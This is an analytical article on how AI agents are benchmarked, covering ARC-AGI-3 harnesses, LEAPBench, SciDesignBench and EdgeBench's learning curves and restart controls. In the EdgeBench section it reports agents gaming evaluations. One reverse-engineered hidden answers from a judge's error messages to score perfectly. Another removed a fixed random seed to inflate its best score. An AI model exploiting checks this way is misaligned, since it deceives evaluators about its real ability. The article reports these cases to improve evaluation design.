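When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the minimal set-up the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes a model chooses to write. The other is the Provider Adapter, which uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

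| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

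With the adapter, effort has little effect on Astra's score. The best and worst scores differ by less than two games' worth, with each of the 55 semi-private games worth 1.8 points. With the Standard harness, the score more than triples between low and maximum effort. Perhaps a model that can't keep its reasoning has to redo much of it each turn, and can only do that well if it can think for long enough.

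Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as it did with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With private reasoning turned off, the model may reason in its visible reply instead, which the harness keeps.

More effort did not make the runs more expensive overall. The most expensive run in each harness was without private reasoning, probably because the model plays worse without it and so makes more moves, each of which is a paid request. Both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort in 167 cases, counting public and semi-private games together. In those cases, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Across the whole test, its runs were about 3.7 times as fast.

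OpenAI put the 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that number spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Since Sol's score came from the Standard harness, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. The improvement is still very large, and better note-taking may account for part of it. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually dense notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and the fact that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

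The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses measures how much better it plays when it also keeps its reasoning and a summary of older events. Measuring how much Astra learned would require a control run in which it had no access to its earlier experience. The Standard harness can't serve as that control because it gives Astra notes and recent history.

### Fewer actions than people

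With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark score can't show a lead of that size, because ARC Prize caps the credit for each level. Two agents could both score 100% even if one consistently needed half as many actions as the other.

By the benchmark's measure, Astra needs less experience than people do to master these games. This doesn't show that it learns the rules from fewer observations, because good planning also lowers the action count. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

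### The ranking depends on the harness

By November, several models were close to 100%. The *Results* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, the first perfect score. But the page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not identify the harness used. ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from both harnesses for some of the leading models. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra, from September.

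| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the *Results* page. It is presumably an adapter score, because it is so far above the model's Standard score.)

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the Standard harness but is slightly behind both OpenAI models under the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that their order means little. The Standard scores separate the models clearly, though they partly reflect how well each model performs after losing its private reasoning.

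The unlabelled column also exaggerates progress. Anthropic's best listed score rose from 30.2% in July to 97.7% in November. If Opus 5's July score is comparable to a Standard score, the like-for-like rise is only to 81.2%, and about a quarter of the apparent improvement comes from the change of harness.

### Harnesses built for the games

The Provider Adapter uses features that any customer can switch on for any task. Other researchers have built harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and some raise scores much more than OpenAI's two settings did.

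Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. It scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers replayed it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

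ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects results like these, most of them self-reported. On the public games they range from 5.2% to 100%:

| Harness | Approach | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | one growing conversation per game, with an optional model of the rules in code | 100% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | checks each proposed rule against recorded history before spending actions | 99.9% | $654 |
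| baseline1 | writes and verifies a program that simulates the game | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam | six agents with fixed roles share files and a simulation | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | general-purpose harness with memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

The entries use different models, so the range doesn't show the effect of the harness alone. OpenClaw had both memory and code tools, so these are not enough by themselves for a high score. Entries that spent more did not always score higher.

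ARC Prize concludes that such results do not carry over to games the harness's designer has not seen, and its main evidence comes from before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. With the Duke University harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

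The example doesn't fully support this. The Duke team's harness targeted three other games, but its approach carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and failed on another unfamiliar game. It would be fairer to say that the gain was unpredictable. The worry is stronger for the near-perfect public scores since then, because anyone can now study all 25 public games while designing a harness. In its paper, ARC Prize calls the public set "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

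ARC Prize's annual competition is a better test of whether purpose-built harnesses generalise, because it uses hidden games. Entrants also have limited hardware and no internet access, which rules out the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. So a purpose-built system with a much weaker model can do well on games its designers never saw, though not as well as the best public-set results suggest.

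*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. This score and the winning score may come from different games, so they don't rank the two systems. Frieder's agent learns about a game only through its context and its own files. It tests ideas with short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the rules it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The files remain when the context fills up and a new one begins, so they work like compaction, except that the agent decides what to save. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

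An agent can still do well when its message history is truncated. Tufa Labs also won the competition's halfway prize in June, with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize (2026), The Duck constantly drops its oldest messages, much as the official harness did with Sol's. But it plays by writing and running code in a live session, so it can keep information outside the conversation. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credits its progress to better models and the use of images. The third-placed entrant warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

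### One interface for all, or each company's own

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how well a general system handles problems nobody prepared it for. It therefore gives every model the same prompt and no tools. If a harness contains strategies for the games, the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. A shared interface also prevents the difference between two models' scores from depending on whose engineers built the better memory system. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, using whatever notes it chooses to keep.

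OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model in isolation. The company trains and deploys its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests a setup its customers would not normally use. It recommends comparing models using the settings of the real products.

OpenAI has the better case on the narrow question of private reasoning. ARC Prize likens its official test to a person walking into the testing centre with no knowledge of the games, but that person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down. The same interface also affects some models more than others. In the December figures, the Standard harness lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48.

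The Standard harness keeps visible notes, so researchers can read what a model wrote about the rules at each point and see when it revised them. OpenAI's argument doesn't address this advantage for studying learning. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, which makes it harder to tell why a model succeeded.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point in July. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are open to every customer and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

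Chollet's line is sensible, but it may move. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside companies' products. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first used to get models to reason step by step and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. Alexis Fox and co-authors, from the team behind the Duke harness, won the paper prize in this year's competition for letting a model use code to search a complete record of its game. If a company built that technique into its standard interface, it would go from forbidden to permitted.

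The adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a product, because it describes the system they would be buying. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models learn when they have to choose what to remember. A score from a purpose-built harness also reflects what its designers knew about the games, and there is no way to subtract that effect on the public set.

### What a perfect score leaves open

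ARC Prize accepts that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, passed the test it had set, and calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the result, while ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's reasons are that the games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal that the designers chose. Work outside the benchmark often has none of these properties.

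Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require agents to come up with new ideas rather than discover rules somebody else wrote. ARC-AGI-3 can't test for that, because once an agent has found a level's rules and reached its goal, it can only improve by using fewer moves.

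## LEAPBench: scoring the whole path and hiding the names

*LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly a language model improves a design from feedback. Its tasks are based on practical problems that have no fixed end, unlike a level of ARC-AGI-3, which ends when the player reaches a goal set by its designer. For example, a laboratory that wants its cells to produce more of a protein can always try another recipe, but every try takes time and money. The benchmark scores the whole series of attempts as well as the final result. It also includes versions of the tasks with the scientific terms removed, to show how much a model relies on what it already knew.

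### Thirty proposals and a stand-in for the laboratory

LEAPBench has 55 tasks. In 45 of them, the model designs something in biology, such as a protein, a nanoparticle or a fermentation process. The other ten come from published randomised trials in education and serve as a separate check on the findings.

In each task, the model receives a list of variables it can set, such as temperature and sugar concentration, and proposes a combination of values. It gets back a single score for how good that combination is, then proposes again, up to 30 times. The earlier results stay in its context.

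*Introducing LEAPBench*, a post by Pareto, the company that built the benchmark, explains that the number comes from a regression model, not a real experiment. Such a model is fitted to known results and predicts results for untried combinations. For the biology tasks, Pareto used more than 2,700 measurements from over 370 published studies. If no two tasks share data, that is about 60 measurements per task, which is not many for predicting how several variables interact.

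### Two scores for the same run

The first score is the best result the model has found by the end of the run. The second is the area under the best-so-far curve. If bₜ is the best result after t proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, one can write the area as an average:

area = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₃₀) ÷ 30

Suppose two agents score zero until they find the optimum, which is worth 1. One finds it at proposal 7 and the other at proposal 15. Both end with the same score, but the first agent holds the optimum for 24 of the 30 proposals and the second for 16. A third agent, the guesser in the table, scores 0.9 with its first proposal and never improves.

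| Agent | End score | Area | Area above its first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the optimum at proposal 7 | 1 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Finds the optimum at proposal 15 | 1 | 16/30 = 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Guesses 0.9 and stays there | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

The area separates the two agents that learn at different speeds, but it ranks the guesser above both. It rewards having a good design early, whether the agent learned it or already knew it. Subtracting the first result, as in the last column, removes the reward for a good guess, but it is unfair to agents that start well, because one that begins at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1.

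The area also depends on the limit on proposals. With 300 proposals instead of 30, the first two agents would have areas of 0.98 and 0.95, so the difference in speed would hardly show. EdgeBench, which gives agents hours to work, fits learning curves to their scores instead.

Since luck alone can raise a best-so-far curve, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, subtract the area that random search achieves in a similar study:

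normalised area = (agent's area − random search's area) ÷ (best statistical method's area − random search's area)

An agent that does no better than random search gets 0, and one that matches the best statistical method gets 1.

### How often the winner changes

When Pareto ranked models by area instead of end score, the top model changed on 24 of the 45 biology tasks (53%). In half of those cases, the reordering reached third place or lower. On many of the tasks, the two winners finished within 1% of each other, but the winner by area got there after a median of 7 proposals and the winner by end score after 15, a difference of about two months if each experiment takes a week.

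The near-ties also explain why the winner changes so often. When two models finish within 1% of each other, almost any second measure could reverse their order, so the 53% mainly shows that the end score is bad at separating these models. The two scores still agree far more than chance would predict. The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain now has twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and the winner changes on 25 of the full set of 55 tasks. If the two scores were unrelated, it would change on about 50.

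### The same task without the names

In the ordinary version of a task, the prompt uses the field's own terms. In the other version, the variables have generic labels, but their ranges and the regression model are the same. A model that has read thousands of papers can start the first version near a known recipe. In the second, it has only the feedback and general habits, such as starting in the middle of each range. The difference between its scores shows what its knowledge of the field contributed:

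effect of domain knowledge = score with names − score without names

Names helped on the education tasks, where the usual view in the literature is correct, just as written rules helped SPRING in Crafter. On the biology tasks, names hurt more often than they helped.

Pareto examined six biology tasks in which the most common choice in the literature was not the best one. When models could see the names, they kept proposing the popular choice even if the results favoured a rarer one. They picked the best option more often when the names were hidden.

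But "best" here means best according to the regression model. Rare choices have fewer measurements behind them, so their predictions are less certain, and the highest of many uncertain predictions is often too high. In some of the six tasks, the popular choice might perform better in a real laboratory, and an LLM that preferred it would be right.

Akke and colleagues avoid this problem by using data sets that already contain results for most possible combinations, so they can look up the answer. They tested five models on seven data sets, 15 times in each condition, with three versions of the prompt. The first gives full chemical names. The second replaces most names with labels such as "ligand_1" but keeps properties such as size and charge. The third disguises the task completely, so the model chooses between options such as a Lamborghini, a birch and a bird.

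Knowledge of chemistry was worth about one extra batch of experiments on average in a run of ten, but the benefit was not reliable (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6). The first two versions often gave similar results, so the models seem to have used the listed properties more than their memory of particular compounds. Akke and colleagues dropped an eighth data set because the models appeared to have memorised it. Names could also mislead the models, as when GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand.

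The two studies disagree about whether names help with biochemical tasks on average, but in both the effect varies widely from task to task. Pareto attributes the models' failures to sticking too closely to the literature, whereas Akke and colleagues, who estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and choices, found that the models overreacted to new results. The models' main weakness was proposing designs close to the ones they had already tried, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records.

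Both explanations could be true. A model that starts with the popular choice and then tests only similar designs will stay near that choice, however much weight it gives the results.

### GP-UCB, an optimiser that knows no biology

Hiding the names also allows a fair comparison with older methods that work only with numbers. Pareto chose GP-UCB, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed mathematically. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that typically assumes similar designs give similar results. For every possible design x, it calculates a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger for designs unlike any it has tested. It then tries the design with the highest value of

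μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose √β is 2. A design with a predicted value of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 gets 80, while one with a predicted value of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 gets 90, so GP-UCB tries the second. If the result is poor, it lowers its prediction for that area and looks elsewhere. An optimiser that went by predicted value alone could get stuck on the best design in a small neighbourhood. One that went by uncertainty alone would waste trials on designs that are probably bad.

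No model consistently beat GP-UCB when both worked with unlabelled variables. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, outscoring GP-UCB on 64% of tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, at 11%. Pareto found no model that outscored GP-UCB on a share of tasks significantly above half. If the 64% is 35 of 55 tasks, a model with an even chance on each task would do at least that well about 3% of the time, but the best of twelve such models would do so about 30% of the time. Gemini may therefore be no better than GP-UCB, while Llama is clearly worse.

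Akke and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. None of their set-ups beat the best statistical method on average, even with the chemical names. The models beat it on two of the seven data sets. Letting a model use the statistical method as a tool did not reliably improve its score.

A model that loses to GP-UCB makes poorer use of the same 30 trials than a method that takes much less compute to run. The model may still be learning, because GP-UCB also learns from every result.

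### Do the models use the results?

A model could do fairly well on unlabelled tasks by following a fixed routine and ignoring the feedback. An evaluator can test for this by falsifying the feedback. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models search for genes that affect a particular property of a cell. In each of five rounds, the model chose 128 of more than 18,000 genes and received the results. In the control runs, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes.

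Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 265 relevant genes across five data sets with the true results, and 270 with the shuffled ones. One explanation is that its successes came almost entirely from prior knowledge. Akke and colleagues suggest another, that the model stays close to the genes listed in its context. Shuffling the results leaves that list unchanged, so the model's choices might barely change either. Either way, the model made little use of the feedback on which genes had worked.

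The five newer models that Akke and colleagues tested did change their beliefs when they saw results, if anything too much. Running the models with shuffled results would show whether those changes led to better designs.

### SciDesignBench: feedback changes the order

A benchmark can also compare a model's first attempt with its later ones. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) has 520 design tasks in 14 fields. In one type of task, the model chooses a dose that produces a given level of a drug in the blood. A simulator or formula checks each design, and the model is told which targets it missed and by how much. The table gives success rates for designs made from scratch in the ten fields used to compare all seven models.

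| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5% | 43.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 53.0% | 55.0% |

Opus 4.6 rises from fourth place to first, starting 5.2 points behind Sonnet 4.5 and finishing 6.5 points ahead. With only 200 tasks, either gap could be noise, but a swing of nearly 12 points is harder to attribute to chance. Van Dijk and Vrkic call the ability to use feedback "orthogonal" to skill at the first attempt. That is too strong, because the two models with the lowest scores after one turn are still at the bottom after 20, one of them in a tie.

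Some of the improvement may come from having more chances, and twenty separate first attempts without feedback would show how much.

Some of the fields, such as quantum circuits and optical coatings, have exact simulators, so scoring errors are less of a concern there than in LEAPBench. Van Dijk and Vrkic warn that where the checker is fitted to data, training could teach a model to exploit the checker's mistakes.

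In another set of tasks, the model had to modify an existing design to meet new targets. After 20 turns, all seven models scored lower on these tasks than on designing from scratch, by 1 to 11 points in the nine fields that allow a comparison. Van Dijk and Vrkic found that models make small adjustments and struggle to abandon a failing approach, much like the models that stayed close to their earlier designs in the study by Akke and colleagues.

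### Training a model to learn faster

Pareto also trained Llama 3.1 8B with the area score as the reward, using more than 5,000 runs from 29 of the biology tasks. The model then did better on 14 of 21 tasks it had not seen. If improvement on each task were a coin flip, at least 14 would improve about one time in ten, so the evidence is weak. The training may also have improved the model's first guesses instead of its ability to learn, since the area score rewards both.

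Pareto has a commercial interest in this result because it sells data labelling and evaluation services to AI businesses, and companies that want their models to learn faster are potential customers. *Unveiling Pareto.AI* describes AI training as its core offering. The study by Akke and colleagues supports the finding about classical optimisers, but the 53% figure and the result on the six tasks depend on Pareto's own regression models.

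*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which trains models to search for relevant genes, describes a reward that isolates learning better. A small neural network chooses genes to test after seeing earlier results, while a frozen version chooses without seeing them. The reward is the number of relevant genes the network finds minus the number the frozen version finds, so a good guess that needs no feedback earns no reward. A network trained this way scored 4.83 on the study's main measure of success, compared with 4.29 for one trained only on the final outcome.

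## EdgeBench: twelve-hour learning curves and the test against fresh restarts

LEAPBench ends a run after 30 proposals, whereas EdgeBench lets an agent work on one task for at least 12 hours and records how its best score rises. ByteDance's Seed research group released EdgeBench in July 2026. Averaged over many tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve that ByteDance calls a scaling law of learning from environments. To test whether the agents were learning, ByteDance also compared one long run with a series of fresh starts. This comparison is better evidence of learning than the curve, because scores could rise smoothly even if the agents learned nothing.

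### Day-long tasks with a hidden judge

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in six families, and *EdgeBench* lists how many of each are public.

| Family | Tasks | Public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 4 | reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal |
| Systems and software | 36 | 13 | design a processor |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | 14 | plan vehicle routes |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 4 | audit insurance claims for fraud |
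| Formal mathematics | 13 | 8 | prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem in a proof checker |
| Games and simulators | 8 | 8 | write a program that plays NetHack |

Human experts worked an average of 57.2 hours on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their time, and 320 hours on the longest. ByteDance chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score, and excluded those that mainly test vision. *EdgeBench* reports that its team and outside experts built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch. The solutions are therefore less likely to be in a model's training data, though that data may still include a lot about NetHack.

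The agent gets feedback from two places. It can run tests and simulations any number of times in its own workspace. It can also submit its work to a judge, which runs in a separate container with hidden test cases and returns a score or a list of errors. The harness limits how often the agent can submit.

The harness also copies the workspace at fixed intervals (every 30 minutes in one documented run) and has the judge score it. The agent never sees these scores, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions without giving it extra help. If the agent tries to finish early, the harness makes it continue.

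ByteDance ran five models three times on each task. After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 51.3 out of 100, GPT-5.5 48.4, GPT-5.4 39.3, GLM-5.1 37.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31.0. Stronger models have come out since.

### The fitted curve

ByteDance fits each model's average best-so-far score with this formula:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here t is the time since the run began. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises around that point. With a ceiling of 60 and a t_mid of two hours, the formula gives these scores:

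| Hours | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 |
| 12 | 51 | 58 |
| 24 | 55 | 60 |

The curve is called a log-sigmoid because it looks like an S when time is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time takes up the same width. On a linear scale, the β = 1 curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens, so it has no S shape.

Opus 4.8's curve is close to that case. A ceiling of 55, a t_mid of 48 minutes and a β of 0.97 reproduce all six of its published scores, from hour 2 to hour 12, to within 0.3 points. On this fit, Opus reached half its ceiling in 48 minutes. It had 39.0 points after two hours and gained 12.3 more in the next ten.

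The formula starts at zero, so it credits the agent for what the model already knew, as LEAPBench's area score does. In a run on the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 started at 42.8 and finished at 67.0, so it began with nearly two-thirds of its final score. A short t_mid may therefore mean that an agent learns quickly, or only that it quickly applies what the model already knew.

### Jagged runs, smooth averages

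Progress within a single run can be uneven. In the gravitational-wave run, the agent had to recreate a published analysis of detector data, including the waveforms and the motion of the two orbiting bodies that produced them. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

Between the fourth and fifth hours, feedback on each part of the score showed that orbital motion was the weakest of the important parts. The agent focused on calibrating the masses in its model, and its orbital motion score rose from 64.2 to 89.0. Orbital motion carries 30% of the weight, so this added 7.4 points to the total. Later, the agent aligned the waveform from one of the detectors, which raised the score for that part from about 47 to 95 and added about 7 more points to the total.

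Other runs improve steadily, or stay flat for hours before a breakthrough. Averaging hides these patterns because a 25-point jump on one task moves the average of 134 tasks by less than 0.2 points, and the jumps come at different times. ByteDance found that the formula fits better as the average includes more tasks. The average curve therefore doesn't predict what an agent will do in the next hour of a particular task.

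### ByteDance's explanation

ByteDance also derives the formula from a theory of how agents make progress. In this theory, a task's score consists of many small units, such as the tests that a program must pass. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and unlocking one makes related ones easier to unlock. In a software project, for example, an agent can't debug much until it has something that runs.

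If x is the unlocked share of the score, progress depends on both x, which supplies the means to unlock more, and 1 − x, which is what remains to unlock. A rumour spreads in a similar way. It spreads slowly when few people know it, fastest when half do, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell. ByteDance writes this as

dx ÷ d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The left side of the equation is the rate of progress per unit of logarithmic time. ByteDance uses logarithmic time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of material to search. If the first level takes an hour and each later level takes twice as long as the one before, the agent finishes the first four levels after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours, so its level grows roughly with the logarithm of time. Solving the equation gives the fitted formula, where x is S(t) ÷ S_max.

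The derivation needs some strong assumptions. Any large group of unlocked units must help the locked ones about equally, so a task can't have a bottleneck that everything else depends on. For the average of many tasks to follow a single log-sigmoid, the tasks must also have similar midpoints and speeds. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the curve can take other shapes when these conditions fail. The conditions look doubtful for a suite in which some runs level off early and others break through late.

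### Other curves fit almost as well

For all five models, the formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours (an R² of 0.997 or more). It also fits longer runs, of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18. These figures sound more impressive than they are, because an average of best-so-far scores is always smooth and never falls, and many curves can follow such a line closely. ByteDance compared five of them:

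| Curve | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in logarithmic time | 0.717 |

The four S-curves are within 0.014 points of one another, and even the straight line, which has one parameter fewer, is typically off by less than a point. ByteDance concedes that "the choice cannot rest on fit" and prefers the log-sigmoid because of the theory behind it. The curves do differ in where they predict the fastest progress in logarithmic time, which is at 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the Gompertz curve and 63% for the Weibull curve.

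ByteDance also fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within a point. That is useful for planning, but there was little left to predict, since the five models' averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points from hour 6 to hour 12.

The bigger problem is that an agent that learns nothing can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent tries solutions at random and finds the right one at an average rate of r times an hour, where r differs from task to task. Its chance of having solved a given task by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that there are many hard tasks and few easy ones, the share of tasks it has solved is

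mt ÷ (1 + mt) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1/m) ÷ t)

This is exactly the log-sigmoid with β = 1 and t_mid = 1/m. With a mean rate of one solution every two hours and 60 points per solution, the agent's average score would be 30 after two hours and 51 after 12, as in the example above. ByteDance treats the Weibull curve as the one that repeated guessing would produce, and takes its slightly worse fit as evidence against guessing. But that reasoning applies only to a single task or to equally hard tasks, so the shape of an average over tasks of varying difficulty can't distinguish learning from repeated guessing.

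### Twelve hours in one run, or six fresh starts

While developing the benchmark, ByteDance saw that luck can greatly inflate a best-so-far score. An agent writing a program to play NetHack removed a fixed random seed because more variable play gave it a better chance of an exceptional game. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its mean was 484.

ByteDance therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each with 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, feedback and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. The restarts had the same total time and at least as many chances to get lucky, but no attempt could build on more than two hours of earlier work.

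| How Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One continuous run | 43.0 |
| Best of six fresh two-hour runs | 36.1 |

The continuous run led by 6.9 points, or 19%. Its score averages three runs per task, so the lead doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

To compare the two conditions at earlier times, ByteDance estimated the best score from the first few attempts by averaging over every possible selection of that many attempts. For example, if three attempts scored 20, 30 and 40, the best of two would be 30 for one of the three possible pairs and 40 for the other two, an average of 36.7. This way, the order of the attempts doesn't affect the result.

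The 6.9-point difference measures only what Opus gained by carrying its work and experience beyond the two-hour mark. It excludes what an agent can learn within two hours, which may be a lot, because each fresh attempt benefits from that learning too. Continual Learning Bench can wipe the agent's memory between tasks because it consists of sequences of separate tasks. An EdgeBench task has no such boundaries, so ByteDance had to divide the run by time.

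Cheating can also look like a benefit of experience under this control, as it would if a memory wipe were used on the airline tasks that accept empty replies. On a fluid dynamics task, an agent worked out the hidden answers from the errors that the judge reported over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. An agent restarted every two hours would have lost the errors it had collected each time. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks where it found such problems.

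### Kept work and kept knowledge

Part of the 6.9-point difference may come from accumulated work rather than learning. The continuous run keeps a working program and can spend its time improving it, while every fresh attempt has to read the instructions and build a first version again.

An evaluator could separate the two by keeping the files and wiping the conversation. ByteDance did something close to this with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 14 tasks, using a set-up called the Ralph loop. At least every two hours, a new agent session takes over the same workspace and reads a progress file that earlier sessions wrote, with the judge's feedback added.

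| Model | One continuing session | New sessions, same workspace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 27.6 |

Losing the conversation did no harm on average, so most of what these models needed from earlier hours seems to have been in the files. They may still have learned, because the progress file can hold lessons as well as a to-do list. The effect varied widely between tasks. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution to its source, GPT-5.5 scored 62.2 with new sessions and 38.5 without them. On a compiler task, it scored 52.6 with them and 72.4 without. The restart test used different models and tasks, so these results can't show how much of Opus's 6.9 points came from kept files.

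ByteDance also tested how much a longer context helps by comparing Opus 4.8 with a context of one million tokens and with one of 200,000 on 42 tasks. Both versions had the same files and harness. The long-context version scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. If the long context mainly helped the agent remember things from many hours earlier, the gap would probably have grown during the run. It shrank slightly, so the long context may mainly help the agent keep more of its current work in context.

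### When a fresh start is better

Studies of other benchmarks also found that a working agent should usually keep going. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs from two collections of long tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, to calculate how agents would have scored under different rules for continuing or restarting. Stopping a working run after a tenth of its budget and giving the remaining time to a fresh start would have lowered the score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Even after an AutoLab run had gone 30% of its budget without improving, continuing would have scored 6.2 points higher than starting again.

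Fresh restarts can help when the agent has stopped working. About two-thirds of the AutoLab runs ended because the agent decided it was finished, often with most of its time unused. Starting a fresh run whenever this happened, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. EdgeBench doesn't let agents stop early, which helps the continuous run. If it did, six short runs might come closer to one long run, or beat it.

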